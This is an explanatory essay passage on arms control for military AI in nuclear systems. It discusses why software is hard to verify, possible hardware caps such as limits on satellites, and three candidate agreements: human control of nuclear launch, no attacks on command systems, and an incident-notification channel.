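Past nuclear treaties relied on things that inspectors could count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. The two looked the same from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement would show what a military AI system might do. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their results, but their methods cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

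Even a perfect inspection of software would soon be out of date. Unlike with a missile silo, a country can replace a program minutes after the inspectors leave and keep copies anywhere.

The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) notes that people often see this as a severe obstacle to arms control, but argues that governments should identify each technology's particular dangers and find ways to control them. Nelson's *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* (2025) similarly favours limiting the qualities of weapons over limiting their numbers.

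Governments could also limit hardware that AI needs. Chyba points out that countries can easily verify the number and orbits of one another's satellites. A cap on satellites could keep any country from continuously watching all of a rival's roads, however good its software was. But companies already operate many imaging satellites for civilian customers, and a cap would require the United States to give up a possible way of limiting the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war.

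Other agreements would cover behaviour. The table compares three.

| Agreement | What it would restrict | How others might discover a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | A use of AI | Espionage or a defector | Insecure countries may refuse |
| No attacks on nuclear command systems | A type of target | Damage or an intrusion | Shared satellites and networks; spying looks like an attack |
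| Rules for incidents with autonomous systems | Little; it requires notice and explanation | A missing or false notification | Depends on trust |

A confident nuclear power gives up very little by promising human control, which is why several have already done so. Perry World House notes that governments have not yet turned these statements into formal commitments. Horowitz warns that countries worried about losing their leaders in a sudden attack may be unwilling to sign. These would also be the countries most likely to automate. Inspectors would also have difficulty telling an officer who makes a real decision from one who approves every recommendation on the screen.

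A pledge not to attack nuclear command systems would not require a definition of AI, because it would cover attacks by missile, laser or software alike. Ellison and colleagues recommend starting with early-warning and command satellites, since China and European states share an interest in keeping space usable. A destroyed satellite would also be easier to notice than an altered program. Entanglement makes such a pledge difficult, because China would have to spare American warning satellites even while they were helping to shoot down its conventional missiles. A cyber version would be harder still, because governments would want to keep spying on command networks.

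The third kind of agreement would be the easiest to reach. Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Governments would tell one another about autonomous systems they had deployed and explain any accidents. Horowitz thinks the naval agreement only slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and expects the new one to work best in peacetime. Governments may also hesitate to share safety methods that would make a rival's AI more effective.

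Perry World House is fairly optimistic about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that their terms would not go out of date at once, because armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it. This is less convincing now that American forces have used a commercial language model in a war, although they may be slower to change their nuclear systems. Perry World House also makes the useful point that agreements could refer more easily to commercial testing standards, which are partly public, than to secret military ones.

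The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could be a start. But if an autonomous drone damaged a Chinese warning radar during a crisis and Washington reported a software error, Beijing would have no quick way to check the explanation. It would have to decide whether to believe Washington while the radar was still out of action.
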